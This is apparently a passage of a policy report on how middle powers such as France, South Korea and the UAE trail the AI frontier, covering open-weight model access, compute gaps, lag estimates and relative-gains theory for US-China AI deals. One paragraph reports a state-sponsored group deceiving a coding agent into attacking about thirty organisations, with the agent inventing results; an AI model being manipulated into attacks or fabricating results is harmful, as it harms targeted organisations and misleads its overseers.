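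An American ban on Chinese open models would not bind a ministry in Seoul, but it could still limit the ministry's access to them. Most organisations use very large open models through a hosting company, often an American one, instead of buying 64 chips to run them. Washington could also make access to its own models or chips depend on how allies behave. The UAE has already accepted limits on cooperation with China in return for American technology. Washington would then control access to both the American closed models and the Chinese open ones that a country had treated as insurance against each other. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise states to store weights at home, with enough chips to run them, and to regularly rehearse the switch from a commercial service.

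### The Western suppliers

A state that cannot or will not use Chinese models has fewer open-weight models to choose from, but the number is growing. Mistral Large 4 rivals some Chinese open models in coding, though it trails the best of them overall. Meta also publishes Muse Spark Open.

Amazon joined them on 1 December 2026 with Ergo, which it promotes as an American alternative to Chinese open models. The Rundown AI (2026), in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% at ten times the cost. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro did better than Ergo on two coding tests. Ergo therefore gives the West a cheap open model but doesn't close the gap with China's best.

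Developers behind the frontier probably gain more from adapting Nvidia's Nemotron models, as Sakana did, than from using them unchanged. Even the largest Nemotron model did no better than the UAE's K2 Horizon in the tests that K2 Horizon's makers published.

Nvidia and Amazon have a commercial reason to keep releasing open-weight models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them and Amazon rents out those chips, so each earns more when other people use the weights it gives away. Mistral depends more directly on revenue from its models, which may be why it keeps the right to charge companies that sell hosting of Large 4. Politically, however, Mistral's releases are more secure. Washington could press Nvidia and Amazon not to publish a strong model, while Mistral answers to France and the EU, though it too needs American chips.

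A middle power restricted to Western weights would therefore lose some general capability but not much coding ability. That supply would also be less likely to end all at once, since it comes from at least two jurisdictions and from companies with different reasons to publish.

### How quickly a downloaded model ages

Nobody can recall a model once people in other countries have downloaded it. The United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s but had dropped most of the controls by 2000, partly because people could copy the software at almost no cost. A state that has Kimi K3's weights and the chips to run them can keep both through any dispute.

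A state that has Kimi K3 but can get nothing newer would fall further behind as the frontier advances. The frontier has recently risen by about 14 ECI points a year, though the gain from OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026 was a little lower, at 12 points. Kimi K3 started about 5 points behind, so at the faster rate the state would be about 19 points behind after a year.

The formula behind the ECI can turn these gaps into test scores. Suppose that at each date testers choose a test on which the newest frontier model scores 80%. The table shows what Kimi K3 should score on that test if scores rise gently with capability, as they do on WeirdML, or steeply, as on ARC-AGI.

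| Time since Kimi K3's release | Gap in ECI points | Expected score, gentle test | Expected score, steep test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 73% | 58% |
| 6 months | 12 | 60% | 24% |
| 1 year | 19 | 47% | 7% |
| 2 years | 33 | 22% | Under 1% |

After a year the lag would be about 16 months, the same as Mistral Medium 3.5's at its release in April 2026. By then, a country with a capable developer of its own would probably do better to switch to the domestic model.

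The scores fall because the tests get harder each time. Kimi K3 would still translate a letter or summarise a report as well as it did at first. Its operator could give it recent documents to make up for its dated knowledge, and further training would help in chosen subjects. A tax office might keep the same model for years, but a bank whose attackers had newer models would probably want a replacement within months.

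## Whether compute and money will widen the gap

Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 chips. Ten months before the model appeared, OpenAI was using computing power equal to about 1.7 million chips of an older type. People who expect the third tier to fall further behind usually base their argument on comparisons like this. How much the difference matters depends on what the leaders do with their chips and how much of that work a follower can skip.

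### The chips on one scale

Analysts often count compute in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. The H200 has more memory but the same speed. Nvidia's later Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and the Grace Blackwell chips that Mistral used, are about 2.5 times as fast.

| Who | Chips | H100-equivalents | What the figure covers |
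|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | Various | 1,743,000 | All research, training and serving of customers |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | Various | 1,190,000 | The same |
| South Korea's first bulk purchase | 8,160 B200, 2,296 H200 | 23,000 | The government's share, for all its programmes |
| Abu Dhabi's government cloud | Over 4,000 Blackwell | Over 10,000 | Public services and regulated industries |
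| Mistral | 3,800 Grace Blackwell | 9,500 | Training Large 4 |
| South Korea's national contest | 3,000 B200 | 7,500 | Three separate teams |
| SK Telecom | 1,024 to 1,536 H200 | 1,000 to 1,500 | Pre-training A.X K1 |

The American figures are median estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and OpenAI's could be from 1.25 million to 2.2 million. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving its roughly one billion users. The other half, used for research and training, was still about 90 times the size of Mistral's training cluster.

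South Korea is giving 1,000 B200 chips to each of its three remaining teams, according to 한 (2026), in *[독파모 2차 발표] '국가대표 AI' 3파전 돌입…정예팀에 B200 3천장 푼다*. The ministry puts the rental cost at 40 billion won ($30 million) per team for six months. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, so the rent for all three teams equals about 16 hours of OpenAI's compute budget. The government is also spending 2 trillion won on roughly 10,000 newer chips, according to 최 (2026), in *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급*. In August, it had not decided which projects would get them.

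India, Japan and the UAE are best compared by their projects and money. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index that the Center for a New American Security published in April 2026 and updated in August, tracks 185 government-backed projects outside the United States and China. The UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the money disclosed, while India has the most projects in the index, 11.

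These totals are a poor guide to computing power because they mix announced plans with money already spent, and because budgets can cover far more than chips. Abu Dhabi's government cloud, for example, has a budget of $3.54 billion, but 4,000 chips would cost $120 million to $200 million at the prices Woodward and Rogoyski use.

### How much compute Large 4 took

A training run's compute is the number of chips multiplied by their speed, the running time and the *utilisation rate*, which is the share of their top speed that the chips actually achieve. The rate is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Mistral gives the number of chips, and Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that training took roughly two months. At a utilisation rate of 40%:

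3,800 chips × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second × 5.2 million seconds × 0.4 ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ operations

SK Telecom's figures for A.X K1 provide a check on the 40% utilisation rate. By a common rule, pre-training takes six operations per active parameter per token. A.X K1 has 33 billion active parameters and a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens, so one pass through the corpus would take 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Its chips ran for about 73 days, which implies utilisation of between 21% and 31%. If Mistral's utilisation was no higher, Large 4 took 1.0 to 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. If Mistral made full use of faster 8-bit arithmetic, the total could be as high as 4 × 10²⁵.

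Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for GPT-5 is about three times the central estimate for Large 4, and its estimate for Grok 4 is 25 times the Large 4 figure. Even the top of the range for Large 4 is below the 10²⁶ operations that Schwab and colleagues set as the minimum for a frontier developer.

Epoch AI still lists Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, and finds that the training compute of frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Counting back from Grok 4 at that rate puts the frontier at Large 4's level of compute around July 2023, so Large 4 was about three years behind in compute. Its lag in capability was much shorter, probably no more than 14 months in October, since K2 Horizon, which scores lower, was an estimated 10 to 13 months behind in September.

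Large 4's final run was also fairly cheap. At the rent South Korea expects to pay, which works out to just under $7 per chip per hour, it would have cost about $37 million, excluding salaries, data and failed experiments.

### What the national shares count

CNAS says that the United States and China hold 90% of the computing power needed for frontier AI. The figure comes from June 2025 data from Epoch AI, which assigns each chip cluster to the country where it is located. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the US share at 75% and China's at 15%, as do Abecassis and colleagues.

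An older Epoch AI ranking, reported in The Ghana Report's *Forget GDP. Meet GDI*, gave China about 10%, followed by the EU, Norway and Japan. Norway has no developer in the third tier, so a country can rank high just by hosting data centres. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) puts Europe's share at 5%.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Many of their chips are in other countries and are used by other companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of the total, and that Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory used roughly another 15%.

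Governments care where the machines are located if they want their own laws to apply to them, and who owns them if they fear being cut off. The figures on use are the most relevant to how fast the frontier moves. Mistral's training cluster was less than 0.1% of the world total by that measure.

### Why less compute need not mean a longer lag

The compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls every year, as developers find better methods and better data. A follower with less compute can therefore reach the same level by waiting. If the compute needed falls by a factor *f* each year:

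lag in years = ln(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ ln(*f*)

Suppose *f* is 3. A follower with a third of the leader's compute is one year behind, and one with a ninth is two years behind. As long as the ratio stays the same, the lag does too, even if the absolute difference grows. With GPT-5's compute at 3.3 times Large 4's, the formula gives a lag of 13 months. That agrees with the rough estimate for Large 4 if the two models are about equally capable. The agreement could be luck, since Epoch AI calls its estimate for GPT-5 speculative.

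Followers also avoid much of the cost of experiments, because they can skip most of the failures once a method is known to work. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI previewed o1, the first reasoning model, and R1 scored higher on the ECI than that preview.

China is the best evidence that a developer can stay close to the frontier with fewer resources. On Epoch AI's figures, DeepSeek-V3 was three and a half months behind in December 2024, Kimi K2 Thinking nearly seven months behind in November 2025, and Kimi K3 about four months behind in July 2026. The lag shows no upward trend, although Chinese developers have had much less compute and money than American ones. Huawei's data centre at Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus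 2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. But Horinger probably has several times the capacity of Mistral's training cluster, so China's record does not show that France or South Korea could stay as close.

South Korea's contest shows that more computing power does not always bring better results. Before the August evaluation, the government lent LG 512 B200s and Upstage 512 H100s, which gave LG about 2.5 times as much computing power as Upstage. Upstage still beat LG by six points on the AAII. LG may also have used its own chips, which would make the result more surprising. However, Motif had the largest allocation of the three, 768 B200s, and the best score.

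### When the ratio grows

By the same formula, with *f* at 3, each doubling of the leader's compute advantage adds nearly eight months to the lag. If the leader triples its compute every year and the follower only doubles its compute, the lag grows by more than four months a year. The structural view is therefore right if followers cannot increase their compute as fast as the leaders.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. Mistral has come close to that pace. When it released Large 3 in December 2025, it said it had trained the model on 3,000 H200s. Less than a year later, it trained Large 4 on hardware with about three times the speed. South Korea's support has grown more slowly, from about 768 chips per team in the first half of 2026 to 1,000 in the second, or about 30%. When vice minister Ryu announced the August results, he conceded that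 support on this scale would not be enough to catch the best models, according to 안 (2026), in *[안광섭 AI 진테제] AI지원 韓中日 다른 접근..."더 줄까"에서 벗어나야*.

Mistral could probably keep up for a few more years. A cluster the size of Large 4's would cost $110 million to $190 million at Woodward and Rogoyski's prices. OpenAI's spending on compute is roughly tripling in 2026. If the cost of Mistral's cluster tripled every year, it would reach $1.0 billion to $1.7 billion in 2028 and $3 billion to $5 billion in 2029. The $3.5 billion in public equity for South Korea's planned frontier programme would cover the 2028 cluster and perhaps the 2029 one. After that, only a pooled project or a very successful company could keep up.

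The leaders may not be able to triple their spending for that long either. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* finds from Epoch AI's data that the cost of the most expensive training run has risen only about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, or between two and three times a year. The true increase could be larger, because laboratories have not published the compute used for many recent models.

Money does not guarantee computing power either. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* models data-centre investment and concludes that getting electricity to a site quickly matters more than energy prices or tax incentives. A European laboratory with the money for a large cluster could wait years for a grid connection while an American rival trained several generations of models.

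### Reinforcement learning and serving customers

Pre-training used to take most of a model's training compute. Reinforcement learning is changing that because the model has to attempt each task many times before the developer can reward the better attempts. A single attempt at a long coding job may take hours and produce hundreds of thousands of tokens. Mistral said that Large 4's gains were still accelerating after three extra weeks of this training. If so, a larger cluster could have produced a better model by the same release date.

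Extra chips do not speed up reinforcement learning in proportion to their number, though. Developers can run many attempts at once, but each round of attempts has to finish before the model can learn from it and begin the next. So a laboratory with ten times as many chips cannot do three weeks of reinforcement learning in two days.

Serving customers also takes up compute, but it brings the leaders revenue to buy more chips and shows them where their models fail. A follower with few customers, though, can devote a larger share of its chips to training. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. This helps followers sell cheap, useful models, but it doesn't help them train better ones.

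### AI that does AI research

The leaders' advantage would grow much faster if their models could do the research that produces the next models. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

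Google DeepMind reported the same month that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). DeepMind credited one new model's unusually high score to more compute and investment. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader there, said in an interview published on 29 November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

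The two reports can be reconciled because OpenAI measured finished tasks, while Google DeepMind measured the overall pace of progress. If agents did half of a researcher's work instantly and the other half took as long as before, the researcher would be at most twice as fast. The gain would be smaller if the researcher had to wait for chips to run the experiments.

The frontier on Epoch AI's index rose by less than one point between late April and 1 September 2026, compared with about five at its usual pace. This is weak evidence against acceleration, since several stronger models came out in the autumn and laboratories do not release all their models.

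Followers may benefit from the kind of research work that AI can already do. In Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), two models failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, and the better of them achieved only 15% of the human method's gain. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could do all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. Agents are therefore better at carrying out known methods than at finding new ones, and followers mostly need to carry out known methods. Engineers in Paris or Seoul can use the best agents too, as long as those agents are on sale.

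Cost is a bigger obstacle. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Mistral's science team has about 300 people, according to Franzen. If each of them used that much on 250 working days, the bill would be $180 million a year, almost five times the estimated cost of Large 4's final training run. OpenAI pays only what its own models cost to run. Mistral would have to pay a competitor's price or use its own weaker model. The competitor could also refuse to sell, or could restrict such research, as Anthropic does with Fable. Automated research will therefore probably put followers further behind if it begins to produce new methods, or if the leaders keep their best agents to themselves.

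### What the record of lags shows

Mistral is the only third-tier developer with enough ECI scores to form a series.

| Mistral model | Release | ECI | Backward lag at release | Gap to the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 118.0 | 9 months | 8 points |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 121.0 | 11 months | 5 points |
| Large 2 | July 2024 | 127.5 | 3.5 months | 2.5 points |
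| Large 2, updated | November 2024 | 128.8 | 6 months | 8 points |
| Medium 3 | May 2025 | 135.3 | 8 months | 12 points |
| Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | 142.5 | 16 months | 19 points |

The growth in the lag since July 2024 looks like strong support for the structural view, but the low starting point of 3.5 months is doubtful. Large 2 scores just above GPT-4 on the ECI, but on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, it was 16 months behind GPT-4. The frontier barely moved in the year after GPT-4, so a difference of little more than a point changes Large 2's lag from 3.5 months to 16. The increase from 8 months in 2025 to at least 12 in 2026 is more secure, because it holds across the 90% intervals for both models.

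Even so, the rise in Mistral's lag may reflect its release schedule more than its compute. Large 3 has no score in the series, and Medium 3.5 was not the largest model Mistral could build. If Large 4 was at most 14 months behind, the lag has already stopped rising.

An ECI score for Large 4 would be a useful test. A score of about 147.5 would match Medium 3.5's lag of 16 months, 150 would mean a lag of 14 months, and 153 would mean a lag of less than 11 months.

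The structural view predicts that lags will lengthen over several model generations and for more than one developer, even if each new model is much better than the last. The opposing view predicts that lags will stay roughly level for any developer whose compute grows as fast as the leaders'. If a developer had stopped buying chips and its lag grew, that would be consistent with both views.

A recent acceleration at the frontier would also take time to appear in these figures. Suppose a follower is 12 months behind the frontier and both gain 14 points a year. If only the frontier then speeds up, to 20 points a year, the follower will still be 12 months behind a year later, because it will have just reached the level at which the acceleration began. The lag starts to grow only in the second year, reaching nearly 16 months by the end of it. The gap in points is an earlier sign of the acceleration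 because it starts to widen immediately, growing from 14 to 20 in the first year. If automated research began to speed up the leaders in autumn 2026, Mistral's lag in months might not start to grow until late 2027.

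## What a third group of developers does to two-power relative-gains arguments

Mistral, MBZUAI and the best Korean developers were all roughly a year behind the frontier in autumn 2026. None of them looks likely to overtake an American laboratory soon, but they could still affect what the United States and China are willing to agree on. A government that fears falling behind its main rival also has to decide how much it cares about other countries. Political scientists debated this in relation to trade and weapons at the end of the Cold War, and much of the debate was about how a third state changes the calculation.

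### Two states as a special case

Kenneth Waltz set out the basic reasoning in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). States care about relative gains because no higher authority protects them, and each therefore has to look after its own security.

Waltz also thought that when there are two great powers rather than several, each matches the other mainly by building up its own strength, so it loses little when an ally changes sides. France left NATO's military command and China broke with the Soviet Union, and neither move upset the balance between the two superpowers. If AI is bipolar in this sense, the two leading powers can largely ignore what France or South Korea does.

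Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, expressed the worry about relative gains as a formula. He was responding to scholars who thought international institutions could help states cooperate without a world government. Institutions can make cheating harder, but Grieco argued that a state may refuse a deal because its partner would gain more, even if everyone would keep to it.

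value of a deal = own gain − k × (partner's gain − own gain)

The number *k* measures how sensitive the state is to the gap. Grieco expected it to be higher towards an old adversary than an ally, and higher when a partner can easily turn its gains into power. But he thought it was always above zero, even between allies.

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, found that the formula favours cooperation more than Grieco intended. Suppose a state would gain 25 and its partner 60. Under Grieco's verbal rule, the state refuses because its partner gains more. But with a *k* of 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so the state accepts.

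Lieshout also objected that Grieco left out what happens without a deal. A state facing a common enemy may sign an alliance that helps its partner more than itself, because the alternative is destruction. He also argued that a large difference in capabilities makes a state less sensitive to gaps in gains. By that reasoning, Washington can worry less about French progress in AI than about the same amount of Chinese progress.

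### Why a third state can change the answer

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepts that relative gains impede cooperation between two states, but finds that the effect weakens when there are more competitors. Two states that make a deal both gain on every state left out of it, so a state that refuses a deal to hold back its partner gives up its own gain on all the others.

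A simplified formula shows the effect. It is an illustration, not Snidal's full model:

value of a deal = own gain − r × (weighted sum of other states' gains)

The state cares only about its own gain when *r* is 0, and only about how its gain compares with other states' gains when *r* is 1. The weights, which add up to 1, describe how much each other state matters to it. Suppose *r* is 0.9, a deal would give the state 4 and its rival 5, and any third state stays outside the deal and gains nothing.

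| Whose gains matter | Rival's weight | Calculation | Value of the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the rival's | 1 | 4 − 0.9 × 5 | −0.5 |
| The rival's and a third state's, equally | 0.5 | 4 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 5 | +1.75 |
| Mostly the rival's | 0.95 | 4 − 0.9 × 0.95 × 5 | −0.275 |

The deal becomes acceptable only when the rival's weight falls below about 0.89 (4 divided by 4.5). If twenty third states share 5% of the weight, the deal's value is still −0.275, but a single third state with 12% makes it positive. The result therefore depends on third states' combined weight, and adding more of them matters only if they increase it.

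The state in this example is very suspicious. Its *r* of 0.9 corresponds to a *k* of 9 in Grieco's formula, far above the 0.7 that Lieshout used. If *r* were below 0.8, the state would accept the deal even when considering only its rival, so third states would not change its decision. The third tier can therefore make an otherwise unacceptable deal acceptable only between powers that strongly distrust each other. That may well describe the United States and China, but nobody has measured it.

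Snidal's other 1991 article, *International Cooperation among Relative Gains Maximizers*, considers states that care only about relative gains, so *r* is 1. Two such states can never both welcome a deal, because one's relative gain is the other's loss. If a third state matters as much as the rival, the deal in the example is worth 1.5 to the state that gains 4 and 3 to the state that gains 5, so both would sign.

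Snidal allowed an exception for cases where a few states matter most, which is a fair description of AI in 2026. In such cases, relative gains may still shape who cooperates with whom.

### Grieco's reply

In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist case instead of confronting it. In the illustration, the assumption most open to this objection is that the weights add up to 1, so every newcomer takes weight from the rival. But an American official who fears China may fear it just as much after France builds a good model. The rival then keeps its full weight, and the deal is still worth −0.5 however many outsiders there are.

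Snidal responded with another proof that his central result does not depend on the assumptions that worried Grieco. A proof can show what follows if a state compares itself with several others, but not whether officials in Washington or Beijing make such comparisons. Grieco's objection therefore remains serious for AI, where both governments talk mainly about each other.

Robert Powell, the third participant, had explained relative gains differently in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991). The states in his model want only to do well themselves over the long run. They worry about a partner's larger share if the partner could later use it to attack them without losing too much in the fighting. When war is too destructive to be worthwhile, they stop worrying and cooperate. Grieco called the model constructive but thought it ignored other reasons states care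 about who gains more.

Powell's condition is useful for AI because it narrows a general suspicion to the question of how easily somebody could turn a lead in AI into an attack. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group deceived the company's coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and the attackers did not need to build the model themselves. But only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and people had to check the agent's work because it invented results.

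Because attacks of this kind take few resources, a government has good reason to worry about an adversary's access to strong AI. It has much less reason to worry about an ally's, since few people in Washington expect France to attack American companies. On Powell's account, then, a French lead would matter mainly if somebody hostile could use the French model.

Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, challenged Snidal on different grounds. He argued that states compare percentage gains rather than absolute ones, and that new states usually appear because an old one breaks up, as the Soviet Union did. Under those assumptions, concerns about relative gains can still obstruct cooperation as the number of states rises.

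Measuring gains by percentage would draw more attention to followers. If a state with 100 units and a state with 10 both gain 5, the larger grows by 5% and the smaller by 50%. Mosher's second assumption fits the third tier less well, because Mistral and MBZUAI did not come from the break-up of an AI power. His model also covers mergers, such as the European Union. A pooled European laboratory would be closer to that case, because one outsider would replace several weaker ones.

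### From months of lag to weight

No government publishes the weights it gives to other states, so the measured lags cannot settle how much the third tier matters. We can use them, though, to work out what one would have to believe for it to matter. Suppose the weight the United States gives a state depends only on that state's lag, and halves each time the lag grows by a fixed number of months. China was about four months behind in July 2026, and 12 months is a reasonable round figure for the best third-tier developers that autumn. As in the earlier deal, the United States gains 4 and China gains 5.

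| A state's weight halves with every | China's share of the weight | Third developer's share | Value of the deal to Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months of lag | 94% | 6% | −0.24 |
| 3 months of lag | 86% | 14% | +0.11 |
| 6 months of lag | 72% | 28% | +0.78 |

The answer changes at a halving time of about 2.7 months. Leicht thinks a two-month lag can be decisive in a contest such as cyber-defence, so a developer a year behind might count for almost nothing there. In manufacturing, a developer's weight should fall much more slowly as its lag grows. A developer a year behind could therefore matter in a deal about industrial AI but not in one about military AI.

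A second developer 12 months behind the frontier would bring the two-month case exactly to break-even. India's Sarvam, which was at least 23 months behind by November, would add only about 1%, even if a developer's weight halved only with every three months of lag.

The weights are different when they are based on computing power. One estimate gives the United States 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and everyone else 10%. With those shares, Washington would give China 60% of the weight, and Beijing would give the United States 88%. If Beijing were the side gaining 4, the deal would be worth only 0.03 to it, and the value would be negative if just one of the ten points held elsewhere counted as American. Probably much more than one point should count as American, because American companies own many of the chips in other countries. An agreement needs both governments, but a third tier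 can make one easier for Washington to accept without making it easier for Beijing.

### Too weak or too dependent to count

An essay on E-International Relations compares concern over relative gains to boxing, in which fighters only face opponents of a similar level. The United States would hardly mind gains by the island state of Nauru, for example. In AI, France may be closer to Nauru's position than to China's. No third-tier developer's model matches the best Chinese models on general tests, and France's Mistral has a tiny fraction of a leading American laboratory's compute.

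Negele and colleagues think that very advanced AI could shift economic and military power between states, but they find that Europe's main sources of leverage give it limited influence over the outcome. Europe also relies on the United States for security guarantees, energy and digital infrastructure. A follower in that position is unlikely to use its gains against the United States, even if they become large.

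Followers also matter less in the two powers' relative-gains calculations because they depend on those powers. Most train on American chips, and several have built on Chinese or American model weights. A power that supplies what a follower needs to improve can slow that follower down, so it has less need to turn down a profitable agreement just because the follower might benefit.

The June 2026 directive fits this view if Washington barely thought about its allies, as Leicht believes. But the order treated a British bank like a Russian one, and Grieco's theory would also predict this from a state whose sensitivity to relative gains never falls to zero. The episode shows that allies had little influence over the decision, but it provides almost no evidence about whether Washington feared their gains.

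### When Japan counted as a rival

The best evidence that relative gains can matter between allies comes from American policy towards Japan around 1990. Japan had relied on American military protection since the Second World War. Even so, Borrus and Zysman argued in *Industrial Competitiveness and American National Security* (1990) that the debate about American competitiveness had to become one about national security, because declining technological leadership would soon undermine American power. Chinworth records that American critics also suspected Japan of using the security relationship to pursue economic gains at home.

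Michael Mastanduno examined whether such fears affected policy in *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991), using three industries.

- **Fighter aircraft.** In 1988 the two governments agreed to develop a Japanese fighter, the FSX, from the American F-16. Members of Congress and officials at the Commerce Department feared that the project would teach Japan to build a competing aircraft industry. The new Bush administration reopened the terms in 1989, obtained a guaranteed share of the production work for American companies and restricted Japan's access to important software.
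- **Satellites.** Japan's government had been buying Japanese satellites to build up a domestic industry. The United States threatened trade sanctions, and in 1990 Japan agreed to open purchases of ordinary commercial-type satellites to foreign bidders.
- **High-definition television.** American companies and some officials wanted public money to answer Japan's lead. The administration refused to adopt an industrial policy for the sector.

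The fighter and satellite cases are hard to explain if only adversaries' gains matter. US officials did not expect a war with Japan, but they were willing to annoy an important ally to keep Japanese firms from catching up. Television is a counterexample, because the US government was also worried about Japan in that case but did not act. Concern about relative gains seems to have been widespread, but whether it became policy depended on who controlled the decision and how officials felt about intervening in markets.

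The precedent applies only partly to AI. In 1990 Japan had an economy about half the size of America's and was ahead in several industries, while France's economy is now about a tenth the size of America's and its best model trails the frontier by around a year. The fading Soviet threat also made it less risky for Washington to quarrel with Tokyo. Washington now has a strong Chinese rival and so has more reason to keep its allies, though the June directive suggests that its restraint toward them has limits.

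Those fears also rested on a forecast. *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* (Waltz 2008, first published in 1993) listed Japan, China, and Germany or another West European state as candidates for great-power rank. Of these, only China has since come close to matching the United States. Officials can therefore give weight to a follower because they expect it to rise, and they may be wrong. According to the essay on E-International Relations, Mastanduno himself warned that relative-gains calculations can be destructive if they encourage protectionism and nationalism.

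There are some signs of similar thinking about AI. In June 2026, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months away. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that officials linked the warning's urgency to the fast rise of Chinese and Japanese models, which had approached the frontier sooner and more closely than intelligence agencies had expected.

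The article's Japanese example was Sakana AI's Fugu Ultra, which Washington could severely weaken by cutting off its suppliers. The officials' alarm is still relevant, because how much a third country matters to the rivalry depends on what governments believe. But the officials may have been more worried about how easily strong AI can spread than about Japan getting richer or more powerful.

### Followers that lean towards one power

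Few followers are neutral outsiders like the third state in the illustration. The UAE shows how a follower can move towards one side to get what it needs. G42, the Abu Dhabi technology group, agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a very large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the White House, the UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to America's and to stop American technology from reaching others.

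The UAE also promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. This is close to a relative-gains clause, because it prevents the deal from expanding the UAE's computing capacity faster than America's. The White House may have wanted the investment for its own sake, but either way it paid attention to how the gains were divided, even with a friendly state that had no frontier developer.

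A developer can also align with one power on chips and the other on models. While G42 was moving away from Chinese hardware, it and MBZUAI built the first K2 Think on a base model from Alibaba. Sakana has adapted a DeepSeek model, and some companies in Europe run Qwen and Kimi. All of them depend on China for newer versions of these models.

American influence through chips is stronger than Chinese influence through open models. Washington can attach conditions to each new export licence, including who may use a data centre, and a developer needs new chips every few years to keep up. A developer that runs Chinese weights on American chips is therefore likely to side with Washington if forced to choose, though it might lose access to better open models.

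In a negotiation between the two powers, an aligned follower can have the opposite effect from a neutral one. Suppose Beijing would gain 4 from a deal, the United States 5 and America's allies 1. If Beijing treats the United States and its allies as a single bloc, the deal is worth 4 − 0.9 × 6 = −1.4 to Beijing. It would be worth −0.5 if the allies gained nothing. Washington might see the allies' gain as a small benefit. So the more firmly the third group sides with the United States, the more bipolar the contest looks to Beijing, and the less Snidal's result applies.

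### What a slowdown would do to followers

An agreement by the United States and China to slow AI development is a difficult test for the theory. CORDIS's *The absolute-relative-gains debate and the possibility of cooperation in varying situations* describes Snidal's model as two states cooperating while others remain outside. Outsiders miss the benefits of an ordinary trade deal, but a slowdown is closer to a *public good*, which people enjoy whether or not they help provide it. South Koreans would be safer if the two powers stopped building dangerous models, and South Korean developers could keep working in the meantime.

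A third state with substantial weight could then save or ruin the agreement. Suppose the rival has 80% of the weight and the third state 20%. If the third state gains nothing, the deal from the earlier example is worth +0.4. If the third state gains 3 by catching up, the value falls to 4 − 0.9 × (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 3) = −0.14. The value is zero when the third state's gain is about 2.2.

How much a follower catches up depends on its speed and the length of the pause. A developer might start 12 months behind and advance at half the frontier's former speed, which is about the rate at which Mistral's Medium models improved between May 2025 and April 2026. During a six-month pause, it would make three months' worth of progress and end up nine months behind. The table gives the remaining gap, in months of progress at the frontier's old pace.

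| Follower's speed, compared with the frontier's old pace | After a 6-month pause | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 6 | 0 | Ahead |
| Half speed | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Quarter speed | 10.5 | 9 | 6 |

These gaps are slope lags. If followers advanced at half the frontier's earlier speed during the six-month pause, the backward lag, in calendar time, would grow from 12 months to 15, because the last frontier models would also be getting older. But the gap in ECI scores would shrink from 14 points to 10.5 if the frontier had been gaining 14 a year. Anyone monitoring a pause would therefore have to compare scores.

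If both powers stopped advancing, followers would reach China's level first. With China four months behind the United States, a follower 12 months behind the United States would be only eight months behind China. At half the frontier's earlier pace, it would catch up with China after 16 months and with the United States after 24. China would therefore have an earlier reason than the United States to object to followers outside the agreement, particularly if they were American allies.

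### Why followers might slow down too

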